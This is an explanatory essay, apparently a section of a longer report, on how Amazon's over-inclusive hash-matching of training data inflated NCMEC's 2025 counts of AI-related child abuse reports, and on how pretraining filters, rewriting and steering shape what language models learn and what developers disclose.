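The explanation came on 29 January 2026 in a Bloomberg story, *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), which The Star reprinted in full as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*. Amazon had been collecting images and videos, including some from the public web, to train its AI models. Before training, it used hash-matching to check the files against a database of known abuse material showing real victims, then removed every match and reported it to NCMEC. A spokesperson said none of these reports concerned AI-generated material.

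*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explained how the reports had ended up in the AI total. Pfefferkorn had interviewed NCMEC and several companies for an earlier study of AI-generated CSAM. The form that companies use to file reports has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, ticking it means the file is believed to contain AI-generated content. In practice, companies also ticked it when a user typed a request for abuse material, when a user uploaded a known abuse image as part of a prompt, or when the company found an old photograph in its training data. Companies could give the reason in a free-text box, but they didn't have to.

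NCMEC had known about this ambiguity since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn interviewed its staff. Amazon also had a separate account for its AI reports. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the details needed for an investigation. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, and that companies decide how much detail to give. Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations, which seems fair, since either could have prevented the confusion with a one-sentence public statement.

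Pfefferkorn's letter first described all 380,000 reports as matches to known abuse images. Pfefferkorn corrected this a day later, adding that many were probably false alarms, because Amazon had told Bloomberg it used an "over-inclusive threshold" for matching.

### A good filter and a bad measuring instrument

Amazon later had people review what the filter had flagged in 2025, and Amazon published the results:

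| Amazon's training-data scan, 2025 | Items |
|---|---|
| Scanned | "Billions" |
| Flagged, removed and reported to NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as CSAM | 4,376 |
| False positives, with reports retracted | 1,093,671 (99.60%) |

Hash-matching can produce so many false positives because matches don't have to be exact. If a filter looked only for identical files, anyone could defeat it by resizing or cropping a picture. Companies therefore often use perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints, and set a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

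A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data. Wrongly removing a harmless picture makes almost no difference to a developer that has billions of others. Missing an abuse image means training a model on it, which could make the model better at producing such images and keeps a victim's picture in circulation. If Amazon scanned two billion items, the false positives made up only about 0.05% of its data.

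The same result is useless as a measurement. The filter flagged about 250 times as many items as were confirmed, so false positives far outnumbered real matches, as in the earlier hate speech example. If Amazon scanned two billion items, only about two in a million were real matches. At that rate, the standard correction for classifier errors would require knowing the filter's specificity to within a fraction of one part in a million.

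The flagged total would also be a poor guide to trends. If the amount of known abuse material in Amazon's data had doubled, the filter would have flagged roughly 4,400 more items, an increase of 0.4%. If Amazon had scanned twice as much data of the same kind, the total would have doubled to about 2.2 million. A change in the filter's threshold could have changed the total just as much.

Even the 4,376 confirmed items do not show how common CSAM is online. Amazon hasn't said exactly how many items it scanned, and the data it collects for training is not a random sample of the web. Hash-matching also finds only material already in a database, so it would miss most new images, including generated ones.

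Amazon says it improved its detection in 2026 and now gets far fewer false positives. If its reports fall sharply this year, someone may make the opposite mistake and take the drop for a fall in abuse.

### What remains without Amazon's reports

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published on 31 March 2026, gave the first breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
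|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data scans | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Users uploading an image and typing a prompt to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
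| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | About 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | More than 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes the three categories of user behaviour together as more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. This total is the best available replacement for the original headline figure, but it is not a count of AI-generated images. The largest category, with 145,000 reports, might include people who uploaded an existing abuse photograph to an AI tool that refused to alter it. Only about 7,000 reports clearly involved finished AI-generated material.

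These figures also show that some of the reaction to Bloomberg's story went too far. Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume and that there had never been a massive increase. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". But 182,000 reports is nearly three times the 2024 total for AI-related reports of all kinds, so reports did increase, though better detection may account for part of the rise.

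The checkbox both missed AI-generated images and counted other images by mistake. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's overview page *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon's reports probably don't affect that comparison, since they arrived without files.

In April 2026, NCMEC's overview page listed 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. By August, NCMEC had changed this total to "more than 400,000", which leaves out Amazon's retracted reports. The number of unclear cases also rose from 133,000 to more than 200,000, and NCMEC does not explain why on the page.

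### The 8,400% rise

On 16 November 2026 Childlight published the index described in the previous section, and a new alarming number reached the headlines. One example is IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives the two figures behind it, which are NCMEC's 4,700 reports for 2023 and its total of more than 400,000 for 2025. The arithmetic is right:

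(400,000 − 4,700) / 4,700 ≈ 84.1, or a rise of about 8,410%

Childlight did not repeat the Amazon mistake, since using the old total of 1.5 million would have given a rise of almost 32,000%. Its percentage is still a weak guide to how fast AI-generated abuse material is growing, mainly because the starting number was small and probably missed many cases. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023, but until October its form gave companies no way to mark a file as AI-generated. Growth from such a small starting number produces a very large percentage.

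The increase from the 67,000 reports of 2024 was sixfold in one year, but even that comparison is uncertain. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and the 67,000 may include them. If so, the increase without Amazon's reports was about elevenfold.

The 2025 figure is also hard to interpret because NCMEC cannot tell how AI was involved in about half of the reports. Childlight itself warned that reporting practices can make it look as if there has been a surge. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) repeats this warning, but its headline includes only the percentage.

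The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) offers a useful comparison because its analysts look at each image before they count it. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Over the same year, NCMEC's AI-related reports grew at least sixfold, even excluding those from Amazon.

The IWF's more recent figures rose faster. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, Pandey (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

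However, 2025 may have been a low year for still images. The IWF's totals imply about 7,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024, and it found only two videos in the first half of that year. If videos stayed rare in the second half, most of the 7,000 were images, so the number of images fell in 2025 before rising again. The 2026 figure would then be closer to the longer trend than it seems.

The IWF's count also depends on where its analysts look. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly different count for 2025 of 4,586 AI-generated images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF confirmed that year. The share among all abuse images online may be different.

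### What an assistant could have said

According to figures published in the autumn of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in six months. Amazon's training-data filter had distorted that number before any model learned it. A model trained on text from that period could therefore have recalled the number perfectly and still given a wrong answer, even if its developer had filtered no child abuse statistics out of its training data.

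A careful assistant could have given a better answer in October 2025 by describing the figure as a count of reports. It could have said, "NCMEC received 440,419 reports linked to generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 a year earlier. Most seem to have come from Amazon, which hasn't said what they contain, so the total doesn't show how many AI-generated images exist." All of that information was already public. Pfefferkorn's May 2025 study had also found that companies used the AI label in different ways.

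By February 2026 the assistant could have explained Amazon's part: "NCMEC received over a million AI-related reports in 2025, mostly from Amazon. Amazon says its reports came from screening training data, that none involved AI-generated material, and that many were false alarms. There is no reliable public count of the rest yet." Adding that the problem was therefore tiny would have been a mistake, because NCMEC had not yet published its breakdown.

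Today an AI assistant could answer: "Excluding the reports Amazon retracted, NCMEC received more than 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025. About 182,000 involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. In about half of all reports, it is unclear how AI was used. The IWF confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Both counts suggest growth, but neither measures how much of this material is online."

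Looking up the figures would help only if the assistant compared several pages. NCMEC's annual report gives 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, and its overview page gives 400,000. The Star's copy of the July 2025 article still has the wording that the New York Times corrected.

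## What filters remove and what developers disclose

Amazon's filter compared images with known abuse pictures, which doesn't require interpreting what an image means. Filtering text is harder because a news story about a racist attack can share most of its words with a post celebrating it. An assistant needs the news story if a user asks how common such attacks are.

### How developers filter a web page

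Many developers start with copies of web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. They then run each page through a series of checks, often starting with those that take the least computing power.

An early filter checks only the page's address. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German-first model for phones, describes a public blocklist that covers categories including adult sites, malware, phishing and fake news. The developers skip every page on a listed site, including harmless ones.

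Another check looks for particular words. One widely used list, from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, consists mostly of sexual terms. The Google researchers who built the training dataset C4 deleted every page that contained any word on it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran the list on samples of Common Crawl and found that "sex", "porn" and "nude" were among its most frequent matches. Such a broad rule removes a lot of reporting. The Bloomberg story that explained Amazon's reports had "Child Sex Abuse" in its headline, so C4's rule would have deleted it, while the misleading figure from 2025 might have survived on other pages.

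A word list can also remove a whole topic. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, used a list designed to catch nearly every negative portrayal of AI. The list flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data, including a great deal of neutral text about AI. The paper accepts these false positives for the sake of the experiment but warns that the method is probably unsuitable for production models. A similar list designed to catch nearly all extremist text would presumably remove most journalism about extremism too.

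Classifiers take more of the text into account. A typical one gives a passage a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a threshold of 0.8 for Perspective API, the commercial classifier that also appeared in the Twitter study. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) found that 0.4 worked best for the same classifier on its web pages. The lower threshold also removes passages that score between 0.4 and 0.8.

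Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character pieces and gave the page the highest score of any piece. With this method, a long article about a hate crime can fail the filter because of one quotation from the attacker.

The choice of filter matters as much as the threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how many mentions of named people each of seven filters would remove.

| Filter | Mentions of people removed |
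|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 1.6–4.2% |
| A list of racist and misogynist terms | 0.4–0.9% |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.1–0.9% |
| Two quality filters | 11.2–44.6% |

The ranges cover four groups of people, divided by gender and origin. The word lists and classifiers nearly always removed women more often than men from the same part of the world. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as toxic, with one flagging only 36% of the sentences that another did.

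The quality filters in the last row keep text that resembles good writing, and they remove far more than any harm filter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the amounts for Beam, the company's first model with publicly released weights. The company cut its English web text from 100.8 trillion word fragments to 6.7 trillion by removing duplicates, pages that failed simple rules, and pages that a quality classifier scored badly.

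A quality filter can keep harmful text if it is well written. One that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

A quality filter might also remove good reporting because its subject is unpleasant. Reflection AI checked for this with a small set of hand-picked pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, two popular open-source quality classifiers scored 0.52 and 0.65, and the company's own scored 0.91. The company also used the pages to test for other weaknesses, so the scores don't isolate the effect of taboo subjects.

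### Whether news about harm survives

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft sorted web pages into three groups. Toxic pages commit or promote a harm, topical pages discuss one neutrally, and safe pages are unrelated to any harm. An encyclopedia's history of riots in the United States is topical, for example, as is a health charity's page on preventing suicide. They had GPT-4o label three million English pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered dataset.

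| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all harms | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, all harms | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Topical pages, which discuss harm, are two to three times as common in the two filtered datasets as in the unfiltered data, which suggests that the filters did not mainly remove discussion of harm. Mendu and colleagues explain that quality filters remove many shopping pages, leaving a larger share of news, health and law. C4's filters also removed most of the pornography but did not reduce the share of hateful and violent pages, as expected when the list of blocked words is mostly sexual.

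A larger share can still mean fewer pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that one common set of quality filters, modelled on a dataset called RefinedWeb, kept 13% of the text. Suppose a developer starts with a million pages, keeps 130,000, and ends up with FineWeb's share of topical pages:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 1,000,000 | 130,000 |
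| Topical pages | 34,000 | 13,780 |
| Topical share | 3.4% | 10.6% |

The topical share has tripled, but about 60% of the topical pages are gone. This loss may hardly matter for a statistic that hundreds of news sites repeated, but a figure that appeared in only one annual report could easily disappear.

Filters aimed at harm can be much less accurate for some kinds of harmful content than for others. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate GPT-4o's labels cheaply enough to filter a whole dataset. For toxic sexual pages, it had a precision of 0.92 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.88. For hate and violence, it missed more than half of the toxic pages (recall 0.44), and about four in ten of the pages it flagged were not toxic (precision 0.59).

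Most of HarmFormer's false positives, across all harms, were what the researchers call reporting pages, which describe an incident without defending it. An assistant needs many such pages to answer questions about prevalence, since news stories about hate crime statistics often open with a particular attack and quote the attacker. A plain table of figures is probably less likely to be wrongly flagged because it quotes nobody.

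HarmFormer's scores measure its agreement with GPT-4o, which also makes mistakes. To check GPT-4o's labels, two experts labelled 491 pages by hand, including 43 toxic and 59 topical pages about hate and violence. In this category, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61, so it caught about 26 of the 43 toxic pages and wrongly flagged about 10 others. If all 10 were topical, it mislabelled about one in six topical pages as toxic.

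That sounds tolerable, but topical pages about hate and violence are six times as common as toxic ones in Common Crawl. If a developer removed every page that GPT-4o called toxic, the result for 100,000 pages would be roughly this:

| Hate and violence | Pages | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Topical | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |

The filter would remove more reporting about hate than actual hate, although most of the reporting would remain. This is a rough estimate based on ten pages, and the experts' sample may have contained more difficult cases than the web does. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one would probably do better, but developers often use small, cheap classifiers because they have billions of pages to check.

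### Where people disagree with the filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters with three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or where they came from. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

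The systems are probably wrong less often than these percentages suggest. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample had more borderline cases than ordinary text. The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

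The students were also more lenient than most developers would be. One opposed removing an advertisement for call girls because sex workers might feel unrepresented, but a company that sells a homework assistant would probably remove it.

The software comparisons covered far more text. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Shutterstock's word list flagged 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people and 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people. For Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard, the corresponding rates were 21.5% and 38.1%. The rates would be lower for ordinary text, which isn't preselected in this way. They still suggest that filters are more likely to remove a page about the abuse of transgender people than a page about card fraud. An assistant could therefore learn least about the harm done to groups that online hate often targets.

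The guardrails tended to flag the same sentences as the word list. Agreement with the list, measured by kappa, was about 0.5 for two of the guardrails and 0.25 for Llama Guard. So a guardrail may also block a subject that a filter has removed from the training data, even if the assistant could have looked up the answer.

The filters also missed a lot of text that the guardrails classified as harmful, so a dataset can lose harmless pages about a group and still contain insults against it. Among the sentences that all four filters had passed, one guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 for toxic or demeaning content.

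### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

A developer can also keep a page's information but present it differently. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored each page from 0 to 5 and used the score to decide how to treat it.

| Score | Examples from the scoring guide | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept the page |
| 1–3 | Mild swearing, unprofessional medical advice, brief mentions of crimes | Rewrote the page with added context |
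| 4–5 | Extremist beliefs, hate speech, instructions for crimes | Turned it into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and into moral lessons |

A brief mention of crime is enough for a score of 3, so an ordinary page of crime statistics could get that score. A developer who kept only pages with a score of 0 would discard it.

Automatic scoring made some strange mistakes. One model the researchers tried gave a harm score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses because of "self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, for illegal activity. The researchers chose a different model and combined it with a second classifier, using whichever score was higher. Using the higher score catches more unsafe pages but also overrates more harmless ones.

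They used a small Llama model to rewrite the text in a dozen formats, including podcasts and school lessons. They told the model to keep the main ideas, explain why the subject was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens (word fragments).

The researchers rewrote the pages for safety reasons. They trained several small models, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then trained them further on maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. A model trained on unfiltered pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. A model trained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%, perhaps because it had learned too little about harm to recognise it. Adding the rewritten pages lowered compliance to 33.6%, and adding the refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The models had 1.7 billion weights, far fewer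 than today's leading models, so the effect may differ in those.

Rewriting a page can remove facts needed to answer questions about prevalence. In one example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It gives the place, the year and the number of victims, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about "some people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The opening that Maini and colleagues print has none of the original's details. A model would learn from it that lynching was terrible, but not when or where these people died. Statistics may be even easier to lose, because an instruction to keep a page's "core ideas" does not clearly cover a percentage in its fourth paragraph.

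The team also tested a method that keeps the original words. They inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages so that the model would learn to associate that kind of text with the marker. When the model later wrote an answer, the software steered it away from wording likely to lead to the marker. With this added, compliance fell to about 8%. An advantage of this method is that statistics stay on a page even if a classifier wrongly marks the page as unsafe.

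### What developers publish about their filters

Users can judge a filter's effect only if its developer describes the filter. In 2021, *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions, such as who collected the data, what it contains and how it was cleaned. The same year, Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed why such descriptions matter when they examined C4 and found that its word list had removed harmless text by and about gay and transgender people, as well as pages by sex educators.

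Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built software that can count and search the contents of very large datasets. They noted that developers usually documented how they had made a dataset but not what was in it. Across ten public datasets, a classifier found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, and a second method found it in 0.01% to 16.6%.

Outsiders can audit a dataset like this only if the developer releases it, and most leading developers now keep their training data private. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that newer ones tended to contain less information about filtering than those from a few years earlier. Google wrote in its report on its first Gemini models that it removed harmful content "based on our policies". Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of a harm filter for ten models or model families, including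 DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that release general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of their training data. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the official template includes the types and sizes of data, the main sources, and the steps taken to remove illegal content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching as steps for removing such content.

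The template asks for a general description of these steps and does not require amounts. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and the Commission's *General FAQ* says companies may add more information. The requirement also covers only illegal content, so a company could remove swearing, legal pornography, the many hateful posts that are lawful and a lot of news reporting without having to mention it in that part of the summary.

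California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. It doesn't require them to say how much data they removed for each kind of harm.

Reflection AI publishes a lot, but its report on Beam gives less detail about filtering harmful content than about filtering for quality. The report gives the amount of English web text that remained after each stage of quality filtering. It also says that the company removed personal data and filtered "not safe for work (NSFW) content from the corpus", but it gives no amounts for these steps. It does not specify whether the NSFW filter covered extremist propaganda or fraud scripts. The company plans to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to its filters.

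Amazon's count of flagged and confirmed abuse images is more detailed than this, but Amazon published it after its reports had distorted a national statistic.

Maini and colleagues propose a standard "data safety report card" for every training dataset. It would show how many pages received each safety score and how often phrases linked to 14 kinds of harm occur per million word fragments. Outsiders could compare the cards for a dataset before and after filtering to estimate what the filter removed. To show whether reporting on harm survived, the cards would also need to count pages that discuss harm separately from toxic pages.

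### Why a share of the training data is not prevalence

If developers did publish such figures, assistants might start to misuse them. An assistant asked how much of the internet is hateful could answer "about 0.2%", the share of Common Crawl pages that Mendu and colleagues' method labelled as toxic in the hate and violence category. That figure is coincidentally close to the 0.29% of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found hateful, which makes the answer look plausible. However, one figure is a share of web pages and the other a share of posts on a single day, and the two teams defined hate differently.

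A collection of web pages is a poor sample of what people see online. Like a count of posts, it doesn't show how many people saw each page. It leaves out private messages, where much grooming and fraud happen, and most posts behind a login. It also combines pages from different years, so it is hard to compare with an earlier period.

Filtering then changes the share of harmful content in a dataset. In the study by Mendu and colleagues, toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4. The share is lower in C4 mainly because its developers removed such pages, so the difference doesn't show that pornography became less common online.

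Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to use. Computer code makes up 35% of Beam's training text, and Reflection AI repeated the best English web pages up to about twice. If the company added more code, the share of hate speech in the training text would fall even though nothing online had changed.

The general relationship is simple:

share after filtering = share before filtering × (survival rate of harmful pages / survival rate of all pages)

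If 1% of pages are hateful, and a developer keeps 5% of the hateful pages and 20% of all pages, the hateful share of the training data is 1% × (0.05 / 0.20), or 0.25%. Anyone who knew both retention rates could work backwards from 0.25% to the original 1%. Developers rarely publish these rates, and even the original share would describe only the pages the crawler collected.

### Why a model cannot inspect its own training data

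Users sometimes ask an assistant how much hate speech it was trained on. It cannot check, because its weights do not contain a list of training documents or a count by subject. A model trained on ten thousand hateful posts may recognise such posts better than one trained on a hundred, but it cannot use that ability to work out how many it was trained on.

The model has even less information about what the filters removed, because deleting a page before training has the same effect on the model as if nobody had written it.

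Outside tests can give partial evidence of what a model was trained on. If a model recites a long passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to recite a passage is only weak evidence that it was absent, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. For a public dataset, an assistant could use a search tool like the one Elazar and colleagues built and report the count. This would be retrieval, and would work equally well for another model's data.

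An assistant can usually repeat only what its developer has published, and it may not know even that. Developers usually write the technical report after training the model, so the report is missing from the pre-training data. The assistant has to look it up, or the developer has to add the facts during post-training or in the instructions the assistant receives with each conversation. Without those facts, the model may use what it learned about older models and describe their filters as its own.

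An assistant running on Beam could look up the report and answer accurately: "Reflection AI says it filtered sexual and other NSFW content from my training data and removed personal information. It hasn't published how much hate speech was in the data or how much it took out, and I can't check that myself." If the user wants to know how common hate speech is online, the assistant should look for a platform's prevalence figures or a study of randomly sampled posts.

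## What a filtered model still knows

An assistant cannot inspect its own training data, but researchers can learn what a filter does by comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained on the full text and the other on the same text after filtering. If the two score differently on a test, the filter is probably the reason. Training these pairs is expensive, so the models are small. Most of those described here have between one and seven billion weights, far fewer than the models behind today's leading assistants.

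### Less toxic output, worse recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the largest early set of these experiments. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of two public datasets, C4 and the Pile. To filter for toxicity, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. Their version of C4 had not been filtered with the usual list of banned words, so the toxicity filter had more to remove.

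The team then tested how well each model could pick out hateful text, how often it continued provocative prompts with toxic text, and how well it answered questions from about 30 datasets. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. The team got the best identification results by doing the opposite and removing the least toxic documents.

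Question answering also suffered as the filter became stricter.

| Removed documents scoring above | Share of C4 left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The models may have done worse partly because they had less text to learn from, as Longpre and colleagues caution, but it also matters which text is removed. A quality filter that left 73% of C4 raised the average score by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that left 76% lowered it by 2.0%.

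Books were the most toxic part of the Pile and also among its best-written. Leaving them out of training reduced toxic output more than leaving out any other source, but it also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text and lowered its average question-answering score by 2.7%.

These results provide little evidence about whether a filtered model forgets particular facts, because many of the questions came with a passage that contained the answer, and a model could get them right by reading carefully. The study is better evidence about recognition and generation, which declined together.

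### Adding toxic text on purpose

Since 2023, developers have come to rely much more on post-training to control how a model behaves. That raises the possibility that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They used C4 as their clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on what people can post. The 4chan share went from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and every mixture contained the same amount of C4. The team trained two models on each mixture, each with about one billion weights.

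Li and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it reads a sentence. If the model has a clear concept of toxicity, a very simple classifier called a linear probe should be able to separate toxic sentences from harmless ones using only those numbers. The researchers used 8,960 sentences that people had already labelled, and collected activations from each of the model's 384 attention heads, which are small components that process the text in parallel. They trained a probe for each head on four-fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

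On average, the probes were about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The gain is small, but the 4chan model had more highly accurate heads, which are the most useful ones for controlling the model. Of the 50 word fragments closest to each model's concept of toxicity, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model and about 6 in the clean one.

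Li and colleagues explain the difference in terms of entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so concepts share space. If each concept *i* corresponds to a direction *v* of length 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a concept has its own direction, to 1, when it shares a direction with another concept. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, adding more examples of a rare pattern made it less entangled. Similarly, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

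The team tested this with steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text. They gave the models prompts about 13 demographic groups and scored the replies with Perspective API.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity of replies (0–100) | Error in predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
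| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, and it lost less of its general language ability. Strong steering nearly eliminated the 4chan model's toxic replies but damaged its language ability more than it damaged the clean model's.

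A simple instruction to be respectful also worked better on the 4chan model, lowering its score from 49.5 to 29.1, while the clean model's score fell from 41.4 to 32.1. After a common form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean one 38.9. After training on good examples alone, the two models scored less than two points apart.

Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text and less well with more. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share by experiment, and it could be quite different for a much larger model.

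Datasets that developers have already filtered still contain a good deal of such text. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) used several definitions of extremist speech to search Dolma, the public dataset used to train the OLMo series of open models. Based on automated searches and expert checks, they concluded that Dolma probably includes hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech, some of them direct calls for violence. The clean model in Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore an extreme case.

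### Removing a body of facts

Filtering out a technical subject has a very different effect from filtering out toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion word fragments.

The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two technical terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents. The strong version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% of all documents in that stage.

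Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows because models can often guess the answers. On the standard test for this subject, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model rated each possible answer separately.

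The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They also did worse than their unfiltered counterpart on the multiple-choice questions, though the drop was less complete. The team found no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. When the team later trained the filtered models on related scientific papers, the models relearned the material slowly, which suggests the knowledge was missing and not just hidden.

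Filtering removed the facts from the models, but they could still read and reason about those facts when someone supplied them. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

Removing 8% of all documents to suppress one subject also removes a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual word fragments (tokens) instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related biology. They used a classifier to label each token in context, since a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. In the most effective version, they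 replaced each medical token with a placeholder and trained the model only on the rest.

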